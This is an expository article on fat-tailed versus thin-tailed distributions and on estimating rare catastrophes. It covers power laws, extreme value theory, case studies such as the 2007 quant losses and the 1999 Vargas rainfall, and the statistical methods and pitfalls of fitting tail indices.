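# Fat Tails, Thin Tails and the Estimation of Rare Catastrophes

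## What makes a tail thin or fat

The tail of a probability distribution covers the most extreme outcomes, such as the largest floods, the deadliest wars and the worst financial losses. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe larger than any on record, one has to extend the tail past the largest observed event, and the estimate depends mostly on how fast one assumes the probability falls as events get larger. Under a thin tail it falls so fast that an event a few times the size of the record can look impossible. Under a fat tail it falls slowly, and the same event is only somewhat rarer than the record. Insurers, hydrologists, seismologists and people who study war all have to make this choice.

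### Heights, fortunes and floods

A distribution describes how likely the possible values of an uncertain quantity are. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman plots the heights of American men around 1960 and gets a narrow hump near 180 cm. The tallest man in the Guinness records, at 272 cm, was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, at 57 cm. Wealth has no such typical value. Newman puts the fortune of the richest American of 2003, Bill Gates, at $46 billion, which is 46,000 times that of someone with $1 million.

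For extreme outcomes, the most useful summary of a distribution is the exceedance probability P(X > x), which is the chance that the quantity X exceeds a given size x. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 7 cm. Then P(X > 189 cm) is about 2.3%, and P(X > 196 cm) is about 0.13%. For wealth, P(X > $1 million) is the fraction of people who own more than $1 million.

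*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the difference between thin and fat tails with pairs of people. If the heights of two people chosen at random add up to 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Height splits evenly because, under a bell curve, two large deviations are far more likely than one enormous one. The chance that one person is more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, so the chance that two independent people both are is 1.8 in a million. The chance that one person is more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion.

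Disaster losses tend to look like the wealth case. A new record can be more than double the old one, whereas the tallest person alive will never be twice as tall as the second tallest. *Fat-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz, 2011) treats these losses at length, and the summary of the work gives hurricanes as an example. Before 2005, the costliest hurricane in the United States was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars. Katrina then cost $91 billion.

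Planners often convert the exceedance probability into a return period, the average time between events above a given size, by dividing one by the yearly probability. If a river has a 1% chance of passing a certain level in any year, that level has a return period of 100 years, and a flood that reaches it is a "100-year flood". The US government adopted this standard in the 1960s as the basis for its flood insurance program, according to the United States Geological Survey's poster *100-Year flood* (2010). The name is misleading because it suggests that such floods come at regular intervals, when a river can have two in consecutive years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, over 30 years and 63% over a century.

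The USGS primer *Floods* calls for at least ten years of records to calculate return periods, but its table of return periods goes up to the 500-year flood. Estimating a 500-year flood from a much shorter record requires an assumption about the tail.

### Thin, fat and in between

The usual dividing line is the exponential distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x is P(X > x) = e^(−λx). Each extra unit of size multiplies this probability by the same factor, e^(−λ). Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than every exponential, however small the rate λ. The Gaussian, or bell curve, is not heavy-tailed, since its P(X > x) falls roughly as e^(−x²). A variable with a largest possible value is not heavy-tailed either, because the probability of exceeding that value is zero.

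Power laws are at the other end. For large x, they follow P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α), where the constant C sets the overall level and the tail index α sets how fast the probability falls.

Some distributions, such as the lognormal and the stretched exponential, lie between thin-tailed and fat-tailed, and they cause much of the trouble in practice. The logarithm of a lognormal variable follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. A stretched exponential is an exponential with x raised to a power β below 1, which makes the tail fall more slowly. In Newman's examples, the abundance of North American bird species is probably lognormal, and the number of entries in people's email address books seems to follow a stretched exponential.

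| Class | Distribution | P(X > x) for large x | What doubling x does to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Gaussian, mean 0 | ≈ σ/(x√(2π)) · e^(−x²/(2σ²)) | raises it roughly to the fourth power |
| Thin | Exponential | e^(−λx) | squares it |
| Intermediate | Stretched exponential, 0 < β < 1 | e^(−λx^β) | raises it to the power 2^β |
| Intermediate | Lognormal | ≈ σ/((ln x − μ)√(2π)) · e^(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) | divides it by a factor that grows slowly with x |
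| Fat | Power law (Pareto) | C·x^(−α) | divides it by 2^α |

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) describes the lognormal as a sort of power law whose exponent rises slowly with size when σ is large. The exponent at size x is roughly (ln x − μ)/σ², so with σ = 3 a tenfold increase in size adds only about 0.26 to it. Over the range that most disaster records cover, this rise can be very hard to distinguish from a constant exponent.

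Terms for tail weight have no standard definitions. Nair and colleagues remark that five people from different communities would probably give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed". *Economic Networks* (2022) counts the lognormal as heavy-tailed, while *Box-Cox symmetric distributions and applications to nutritional data* (2016) reserves "heavy" for tails that behave like powers and so classes the lognormal as light-tailed. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) records another convention, in which "heavy" means infinite variance. Taleb avoids "heavy" and uses "fat" for power laws and for other tails extreme enough to look like power laws.

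From here on, "thin-tailed" means that exceedance probabilities fall at least as fast as an exponential. Variables with an upper limit count as thin-tailed. "Heavy-tailed" means that exceedance probabilities fall more slowly than any exponential, and "fat-tailed" means that they fall roughly as a power of size. Every fat tail is therefore heavy, but some heavy tails, such as the lognormal's, are not fat. Corral uses the words the same way.

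### The tail index

Taking logarithms of the power law gives ln P(X > x) = ln C − α·ln x. This is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. On the same plot, a thin tail bends downward more and more steeply, while a lognormal bends downward gently.

The straight line has an equivalent in plain arithmetic. Compare the chance of exceeding 2x with the chance of exceeding x:

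P(X > 2x) / P(X > x) = C·(2x)^(−α) / (C·x^(−α)) = 2^(−α)

The size x cancels, so doubling x divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α anywhere in the tail. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Hu, 2026) cites evidence that American wealth has a tail index near 1.5. Since 2^1.5 is about 2.8, there should be about 2.8 times as many people worth over $10 million as over $20 million, and the same ratio should hold between $1 billion and $2 billion. Newman shows that only power laws have this property, which is why some authors call them scale-free. Doubling the size of a loss multiplies its return period by 2^α, so if α = 1, a loss twice as large as the 100-year loss has a return period of 200 years.

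Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) point out in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* that real data rarely follow a power law at all sizes. More often, the power law holds only above some minimum size, and the shape of the distribution below that minimum does not affect α.

A smaller α means a fatter tail, and even modest differences in α greatly change the share of the total that comes from the largest cases. Hu's own estimates of α for wealth are 1.60 in Germany, 1.62 in Italy and about 2.1 in Australia and the Netherlands. If a whole distribution follows a power law with α above 1, the largest fraction p of cases accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. Hu calculates that the top 1% hold 4.6% of the total when α = 3 and 21.5% when α = 1.5. The same formula applies to losses, so at α = 1.1 the worst 1% of disasters would do about 66% of all the damage.

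As α falls further, ordinary averages stop existing. For a quantity that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve of P(X > x). Under a power law that curve is C·x^(−α) in the tail, and the area beneath it is finite only if α is greater than 1. At α = 1 exactly, the area out to size M grows as the logarithm of M and never levels off. The variance needs the mean of X² as well. Since X² exceeds y whenever X exceeds √y, the chance of that is C·y^(−α/2), and the area is finite only if α/2 is greater than 1. So:

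- when α ≤ 2, there is no finite variance;
- when α ≤ 1, there is no finite mean either.

In general, the average of X^k is finite only when k is below α. For the thin and intermediate distributions in the table, including the lognormal, it is finite for every positive k.

Any list of actual losses has a finite average, but Newman points out that when the mean is infinite, the average of one list is no guide to the average of the next. The largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 0.8, collecting ten times as many events makes the largest about 18 times bigger and raises the average by a factor of about 1.8, so the average does not settle as more data come in. This makes a risk nearly impossible to insure, because a premium has to cover the expected loss. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, treat a finite expected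 loss as a necessary condition for insurability, and they found that losses from cyberattacks reported to the French gendarmerie meet it. With α between 1 and 2 the mean is finite, but sample averages approach it slowly, and the usual error bars are unreliable because they depend on the variance, which is infinite.

The α in a published paper may not be the tail index. Many papers describe a power law by its density, the curve whose area between two sizes gives the chance of landing between them. The density is the rate at which the exceedance probability falls, so it is proportional to x^(−(α+1)), and its exponent is one larger than the tail index. Newman uses α for this larger number, as do Clauset and colleagues. Newman's table gives 1.80 for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 (battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought) and 2.09 for the largest American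 fortunes, so the tail indices are 0.80 and 1.09. Reading 1.80 as the tail index for wars would imply a finite mean intensity, but the fitted power law has an infinite mean. The actual mean must be finite, because a war cannot kill more than the whole population. Corral uses "tail index" to mean 1/α.

### Extreme value theory

The central limit theorem explains why bell curves turn up so often: sums of many independent quantities tend toward one, provided that the variance is finite. Extreme value theory is the counterpart for maxima. Take the highest river level in each year, or the largest claim in each batch of a thousand. Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko showed that if the maxima of larger and larger batches of independent draws, after suitable shifting and rescaling, settle into any fixed shape at all, that shape belongs to a single family, the generalized extreme value distribution. *Random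 Pareto front surfaces* (2024) gives it as:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location and σ the scale (they are no longer a mean and a standard deviation). The shape parameter ξ sets the type of tail. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, which has a fat tail with α = 1/ξ. As ξ goes to zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel type, whose tail falls like an exponential. A negative ξ gives the Weibull type, which has an upper limit. Engineers use a different Weibull distribution for failure times, which, as *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) explains, has no upper limit and belongs to the Gumbel type.

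The Gumbel type includes distributions with different kinds of tail. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that the Gaussian has ξ = 0. The exponential, the stretched exponential and the lognormal do too. A true ξ of zero therefore rules out a fat tail, but the tail could still be thin or merely heavy, and the two can give quite different probabilities for an event far larger than any on record.

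Working with yearly maxima wastes data, because the second-worst flood of a bad year may be larger than the worst flood of a quiet one. The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and keep everything above it. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved a matching theorem for these exceedances. Under the same conditions as before, and for a high enough threshold, they approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

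P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape parameter ξ is the same as in the formula for maxima, while σ depends on the threshold u. When events above u are rare, the yearly probability of exceeding u + y is approximately the yearly chance of exceeding u multiplied by the probability that an event above u also exceeds u + y. The return period is one divided by this yearly probability.

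When ξ is positive and y is large, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters and the formula becomes a power law with α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, it becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the bracket shrinks as y grows and reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so nothing can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. If a river's floods above 10 metres have σ = 2 metres and ξ = −0.2, the highest possible flood is 10 + 2/0.2 = 20 metres, and a flood of 21 metres has a probability of zero. With ξ = 0 and the same σ, about 4 in every 1,000 floods that pass 10 metres would also pass 21.

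A negative ξ always implies a finite upper bound, but a bounded variable can still have ξ = 0 if its probability falls quickly enough near the bound. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) states that a finite upper bound makes ξ negative, which is true of most bounded distributions in common use.

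## How the same records give different probabilities

Suppose that each year a region has a 10% chance of a loss of at least $1 billion and a 1% chance of a loss of at least $2 billion. Nothing much larger has ever happened there. To estimate the chance of a loss of at least $10 billion, an insurer has to choose a formula for the tail, fit it to the two known points and use it to calculate the chance at $10 billion.

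### Three tails through two points

For a power law, P(X ≥ x) = C·x^(−α). At x = 1 the formula reduces to C, so C = 0.1. Going from 1 to 2 units divides the probability by 10, which means that 2^α = 10 and α = ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 3.32. At 10 units this gives

P(X ≥ 10) = 0.1 × 10^(−3.32) ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁵

or once in about 21,000 years.

For an exponential, the two known points mean that each extra unit multiplies the probability by 0.1. Getting from 2 units to 10 takes eight such steps:

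P(X ≥ 10) = 0.01 × 0.1⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰

or once in ten billion years.

For a Gaussian-like tail, the logarithm of the probability falls as the square of the size, so log₁₀ P(X ≥ x) = a − b·x². The known points require a − b = −1 and a − 4b = −2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 1/3, and then a = −2/3. At 10 units:

log₁₀ P(X ≥ 10) = −2/3 − 100/3 = −34

The probability is 10⁻³⁴, which for any practical purpose is zero. (An ordinary bell curve, with its mean and standard deviation chosen to match the same two points, gives about 6 × 10⁻²⁷. That is 60 million times larger and makes no difference to the insurer.)

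Between 1 unit and 2, the probability falls by one factor of ten under all three formulas, because all three are fitted to the same records. Between 2 and 10, it falls by 2.3 factors of ten under the power law, 8 under the exponential and 32 under the Gaussian-like tail. Under the power law, the probability falls tenfold each time the size doubles, and there are only 2.3 doublings between 2 and 10. Under the exponential, it falls tenfold with each added unit, and under the Gaussian-like tail, with each increase of 3 in the square of the size.

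A lognormal through the same two points falls between the power law and the exponential:

| Loss of at least | Power law | Lognormal | Exponential | Gaussian-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 units | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 units | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 units | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10 units | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10³⁴ |

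At 1.5 units the formulas hardly differ. They predict between 2.6 and 3.8 losses of that size in a century of records, a range too narrow to tell them apart. At 10 units the choice of formula determines whether the estimated risk is negligible. An insurer covering 1,000 such regions, all independent, should expect a 10-unit loss somewhere every 21 years under the power law and every ten million years under the exponential. The power law's probability is so much larger than the others that it would dominate an average of them.

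### The same variance with a different tail

Two distributions can also share a mean and a variance and still disagree about extremes. The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which can arise when the variance of a bell curve is unknown, has a single symmetric hump like the Gaussian but a fat tail with α = 3. Its variance is 3, so dividing the variable by √3 gives it a standard deviation of 1, the same as a standard Gaussian. The chance of landing more than k standard deviations above the mean is then

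P(X > k) = (1/π) · [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)]

| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Student t, same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Moderately large values are rarer under the fat-tailed Student t than under the Gaussian. The variance is the average squared deviation, and a few enormous values contribute much of the Student t's variance, so it has fewer values between one and two standard deviations than a Gaussian with the same variance. The two exceedance curves cross at about 2.1 standard deviations, and most datasets have few observations beyond that point. Among 1,000 observations, the expected number above two standard deviations is 23 under the Gaussian and 20 under the Student t. The expected number above five is 0.0003 under the Gaussian and 1.6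 under the Student t.

Past the crossing, the probabilities depend only on the formulas. Between 5 and 10 standard deviations, the Student t's probability falls by a factor of 7.7, close to the 2³ = 8 of a pure power law with α = 3, while the Gaussian's falls by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

### The market moves of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares lost heavily. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

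In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often large losses should occur under a bell curve, assuming 250 trading days a year. A loss of five standard deviations should occur once in 13,932 years, one of seven once in about 3.1 billion years, and one of 25 once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They suggest that investors had to conclude their bankers were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

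In a footnote, Dowd and colleagues consider the defence that real losses have fatter tails than a bell curve. They call this true but irrelevant, since moving the probability's decimal point by a hundred places would still leave the event practically impossible. But a fat tail can move it much further. Under the Student t above, a day of 25 standard deviations has a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about once in 300 years of trading, compared with once in 10¹³⁵ years under the bell curve.

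A fat tail could explain one 25-standard-deviation day, but it explains "several days in a row" less well. If days are independent, the Student t distribution predicts two such days in a row about once in 22 million years, so something else must explain the run.

Taleb discusses the earlier collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, which at least two of its partners described as a "10 sigma" event. He treats this description as evidence against a Gaussian distribution, using Bayes' rule with a power law as the only alternative. By the figures in the table, a move of ten standard deviations is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times more likely under the Student t than under the Gaussian. Someone who gave the Student t one chance in a million before such a move should favour it by more than ten trillion to one afterwards.

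The argument's weakness is that it considers only two candidates. A Gaussian with a larger standard deviation would also explain the move, and so would one whose standard deviation rose that week. Bayes' rule can be used to reject the fund's particular Gaussian, but not to determine whether its shape or its scale was wrong unless the candidates include both possibilities.

There are good reasons to put the wrong scale on the list. In *Why banks failed the stress test*, a speech given as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, Haldane (2009) compared the calm decade before the crisis with much longer British records. The long-run standard deviation was 4 times larger for GDP growth, 5 times for unemployment, 7 times for inflation and 12 times for earnings. These are economic series, not hedge fund returns, but they suggest how far off a scale taken from quiet years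 can be. If a model's standard deviation is five times too small, a "25-sigma" day is really a five-sigma day. If it is ten times too small, the day is a 2.5-sigma one, which a bell curve would produce once or twice a year.

Haldane's figures for share prices also suggest a fat tail. The three worst months in the history of British shares would have been moves of 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 standard deviations, judged by the calm decade. Kurtosis, a measure of how much the extremes contribute to the spread, was 16 times higher for shares over the full record than over the calm decade. Haldane and Nelson (2012), in *Tails of the unexpected*, later found more extreme values than a bell curve would produce in more than three centuries of share prices, and also in rainfall, earthquakes and solar flares. It seems safe to say that share returns have fat tails, but it is less clear how much of the August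 2007 surprise came from them.

Dependence between positions is a third candidate, and it can produce the 25 standard deviations that Viniar reported. If a fund has 100 equal positions, each with standard deviation s, and they move independently, the fund's standard deviation is s/10. If they all fall by 2.5s on the same day, the fund also falls by 2.5s, which is 25 times its standard deviation, even though a fall of that size is not very unusual for any single position.

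Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that something like this happened. They think that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to meet a demand for cash, and that the sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which made the losses worse. The timing fits this account, since the model-driven funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August while the wider share and bond markets moved relatively little, and much of the price movement reversed on 10 August. A forced sale lasting several days would also explain why bad days came in a row. Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because they had no access to the funds' records and relied on a simulated trading strategy and public data.

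*WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of quantitative models in finance, uses the same simulated strategy. The strategy lost about 25% over three days. Based on 2006 volatility, that is a loss of seven standard deviations, which has a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹² under a bell curve. According to the paper, a longer history of share returns probably would not have helped much, because markets change.

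### The rainfall in Vargas

On 14, 15 and 16 December 1999, the airport at Maiquetía, on the coast of the Venezuelan state of Vargas, recorded 120, 410.4 and 290 mm of rain. The landslides and debris flows that followed killed an estimated 30,000 people. Between 1961 and that storm, the airport's wettest day had brought 140 mm, according to *Dragon-kings* (2012). In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) asked whether the earlier records had given any warning.

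The standard method at the time was to fit a Gumbel distribution to the wettest day of each year, which fixes the shape parameter ξ at zero regardless of the data. With the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), ξ is estimated from the data, so the fitted distribution can have a fat tail. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005) compared the two in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* and then refined the model further. The return periods below are for a day with 410.4 mm of rain and come from data that exclude the 1999 storm. The 50-year probabilities are calculated from these return periods.

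| Model | Return period (years) | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best fit | 17,600,000 | 0.0003% |
| Gumbel, Bayesian | 2,170,000 | 0.002% |
| GEV, best fit | 4,280 | 1.2% |
| GEV, Bayesian | 660 | 7% |
| Daily data, no seasons, Bayesian | 260 | 17% |
| Daily data, two seasons, Bayesian | 130 | 32% |

The Bayesian versions average over parameter values that are plausible given the data, instead of using only the best-fitting ones. The estimates in the last two rows use every day above a threshold, and the final one also allows the wet and dry seasons to have different tails.

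Most of the change comes from freeing the shape parameter, which shortens the return period by a factor of about 4,100. Averaging over the parameters then shortens it by a factor of 6.5, using daily data by 2.5, and accounting for seasons by 2. The choice of time unit does not seem to explain this result. *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (2003), by the same three people, found broadly similar results for rainfall totalled over several days.

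A flexible model would not necessarily have revealed the danger. Coles and Pericchi left the storm out of the fit, but they knew about it when they chose their model. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, show how much depended on such choices. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which also leaves ξ free, to the data for December to April, leaving out December 1999. With a threshold that 3% of days exceed, they got ξ = 0.27 and a return period of about 600 years. With a threshold that 1% of days exceed, they got ξ = −0.03 and a return period of 30 million years. Neither fit looked poor, and the standard error of ξ was 0.14 in both cases, so the data gave little basis for choosing between them. The higher threshold, which would normally be the better choice in theory, gave the lower estimate of the risk.

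Süveges and Davison suspect that the rain came from a mixture of weather types. A common type with a thin tail might produce most of the very wet days, while a rarer type with a fat tail usually brings less rain but occasionally causes a catastrophe. If so, raising the threshold would discard much of the evidence about the rarer type. In a later paper, *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012), they blame the failure of the standard models on both the wrong tail and poor treatment of the clustering of extreme days. Clustering also matters for the damage, since 290 mm fell on the day after the record.

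Some of the missing evidence predates the daily rainfall series, which starts in 1961. In *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, Belzile and Davison (2020) mention that a flood in February 1951 reportedly brought 282 mm to Maiquetía over consecutive days, while a station in the nearby mountains recorded 529 mm. Using the daily series up to November 1999, they estimated that the wettest day in 50 years has an even chance of exceeding 148 mm, with a 95% interval of 109 to 247 mm for this level. The interval extends 99 mm above the estimate but only 39 mm below it, so the usual "plus or minus" error bar would have understated the risk.

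The Gumbel model failed in Nicaragua as well as in Vargas. In 1998 Hurricane Mitch sent about 4,000 million cubic metres of water into Lake Managua, more than double the previous record. With this event again excluded from the data, Sisson and colleagues estimated its return period at 823,570 years under the best-fitting Gumbel model and 916 years under the GEV.

Both cases are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, since people study these places because disasters struck them. If the world had 5,000 independent rain gauges, a once-in-4,280-years day would turn up at one of them about once a year, and researchers would study it. But this selection effect doesn't make the Gumbel figure for Vargas plausible, because a once-in-17.6-million-years day would turn up among those gauges only once in about 3,500 years.

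A changing climate is harder to rule out. Sisson and colleagues found no sign of a trend in the Managua data, but they warn that even slight changes in the general climate could greatly alter the region's hurricanes. The effect of such a change depends on the tail. In the example with losses of 1 and 2 units, making every loss 20% larger raises the chance of a loss of at least 10 units by a factor of 1.8 under the power law, 46 under the exponential and about 15 billion under the Gaussian-like tail. So if the tail is thin, a modest error in the scale can make a quite possible event look impossible, and a surprise of many standard deviations does not by itself show that the true tail is fat.

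## How far data and theory can identify the tail

To find out whether a tail is fat, researchers usually follow a procedure from Clauset and colleagues. They choose a threshold, fit a power law to all recorded events above it to estimate the tail index, test the fit, and compare the power law with other distributions.

### The standard procedure

Suppose first that the threshold x_min is known and that k events exceed it. The Hill estimator of the tail index is

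α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

where the sum runs over those k events. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of α under which the observed sizes are most probable. It works because ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α under a power law, so the average logarithm estimates 1/α.

Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $1 million: 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 million. Their logarithms add up to 4.46, so α̂ = 5/4.46 ≈ 1.12. If the largest loss had been $80 million, the sum would be 6.76 and α̂ would be 0.74. A single loss can therefore move the estimate from above 1, where the mean is finite, to below 1, where it is infinite.

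In practice the threshold is unknown. If it is too low, the fit includes events that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit leaves out events that do. Clauset and colleagues fit α above every possible threshold. For each fit they measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the fitted exceedance probability and the observed share of events above the same size, and they keep the threshold with the smallest distance. In their simulations this worked well with about 1,000 or more events above the threshold. Few records of catastrophes have that many, and the Vargas rainfall shows how much the choice of threshold can matter.

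Any data set, even a list of people's heights, has a best-fitting power law, so the next step is a goodness-of-fit test. Clauset and colleagues generate a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resample the real data below it. They fit a power law to each artificial data set from scratch and measure its distance from that fit. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that are farther from their own fits than the real data are from theirs. They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

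Passing this test means little when the sample is small. In simulations, samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential all passed on average.

The last step compares the power law with a rival through the log-likelihood ratio

R = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two fitted densities. A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival. R also varies by chance, so Vuong's test compares it with its standard error. If R is small by that measure, the data do not settle which distribution is better.

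### Straight lines on log-log plots

An older method, dating from Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, is to plot the data on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Clauset and colleagues tried it on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5.

| Method | Estimated α | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram, equal bins | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram, logarithmic bins | 0.19 | 0.02 |
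| Line through the ranked values | 1.487 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.50 | 0.02 |

The line through the ranked values gives an estimate close to the true value, but the difference is more than 40 times the reported standard error. Ordinary regression assumes independent Gaussian errors of similar size, but a histogram bin with one event is much noisier than a bin with a thousand, and taking logarithms makes this worse. Neighbouring points on a ranked plot are also not independent, since each counts all the events above it. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* contains an earlier warning that such fits can be "grossly erroneous". *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026), which fits power laws to the areas of clouds, cites that paper for a bias of up to 36%.

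A good-looking line is also weak evidence for a power law. The usual measure of fit, R², comes out high for a lognormal too.

### What the tests have found

Clauset and colleagues ran their procedure on 24 data sets conjectured to follow power laws. They found that 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web, which had failed that test. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. With 59 electrical blackouts above the threshold, they couldn't firmly exclude even an exponential.

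In a typical case, the 70 wars above the threshold passed the test for a power law with p = 0.20, but the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports the same for terrorist attacks. For almost a dozen data sets, including earthquakes and forest fires, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure power law. The cut-off multiplies the density by e^(−λx), which makes the far tail thin.

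*Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) cites later work that applied the procedure to about 1,000 networks, with similar results. A lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of cases.

Choosing the threshold automatically introduces error. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, studied a version of the procedure that treats the number of links at each node of a network as continuous. In the network models Wang analysed, the selected threshold leaves a bias about as large as the random sampling error. Both shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, so collecting more data doesn't make the bias negligible relative to the sampling error.

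Ties also affect the estimate, because many nodes can have exactly the threshold number of links. In 9.9% of 3,440 observed data sets, counting more or fewer of the tied nodes moved the estimated tail index across 2, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. In one co-author network, Wang obtained an α̂ of 6.05 when searching all thresholds and 3.02 when restricting the search. Counts of deaths and victims are also whole numbers, and a continuous fit to them can be inaccurate if the threshold is low. *A goodness-of-fit test for the Zeta distribution with unknown parameter* (2025) adds a test for the whole-number version of the power law.

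Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used the standard procedure to forecast cyber catastrophes. From insurance claims for 2020 to 2024, they extracted about 150 events with at least two victims, using the number of victim organisations as a stand-in for economic loss. The power law easily passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.52), with a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

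They then resampled the events 10,000 times and refitted the power law each time. An event 100 times the size of the MOVEit file-transfer software breach, the largest in the data, had an average return period of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The spread is so wide that the average means little. The samples with the thinnest tails also dominate the average, because they give the longest return periods. Averaging the yearly probabilities instead would give a shorter return period.

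Henderson and colleagues conclude that cyber risk is more acceptable to insurers than people think. But a tail index of 0.74 implies an infinite mean. If losses scale with victims, the conclusion therefore depends on something outside the fitted model, such as policy limits or a tail that falls off faster at extreme sizes.

### Fifty events above the threshold

Even if the power law is correct and the threshold is known, the tail index remains uncertain. The standard error of its estimate, α̂, is roughly α̂/√k, where k is the number of events above the threshold. With 50 such events and α̂ = 1.5, the standard error is about 0.21, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 1.9.

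This range matters more the further one extrapolates. The chance that an event above the threshold also exceeds 100 times the threshold is 100^(−α):

- 1 in 160 if α = 1.1;
- 1 in 1,000 if α = 1.5;
- 1 in 6,300 if α = 1.9.

The highest of these is about 40 times the lowest. The ratio would be about 6 at 10 times the threshold and about 250 at 1,000 times. Reducing the ratio to 2 at 100 times the threshold would require about 1,500 events.

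The mean is uncertain as well. Under a power law, the mean size of events above the threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, or 11 times the threshold if α = 1.1 and 2.1 times if α = 1.9.

The average of the observed events is usually lower than the true mean. Suppose α = 1.1 and the record holds 1,000 events. The largest 0.1% of events then account for 53% of the true mean, by the formula for the share of the largest cases. A record of 1,000 events has a 37% chance of containing none that large, and its average is then typically about 5 times the threshold instead of the true 11. A few records contain an extremely large event, and their averages are far too high. The sample mean is therefore correct on average over many records but too low in most of them. Taleb calls the part of the distribution beyond the largest observation the "hidden tail". Cooke and colleagues also warn against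 forecasting from historical averages when tails are fat.

### How much data an average needs

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of how slowly averages settle. Let M(n) be the average absolute distance between the sum of n observations and its expected value. For a Gaussian, M(n) grows as √n, so the error of the average, M(n)/n, shrinks as 1/√n. Taleb defines κ by

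M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ))

A Gaussian has κ = 0. At κ = 1 the error of the sum grows in proportion to n, the number of observations, so collecting more data doesn't improve the average. For 30 observations, κ is 0.19 for a Student t with α = 3, 0.32 for a Pareto (pure power law) with α = 3, and 0.79 for a Pareto with α = 1.25.

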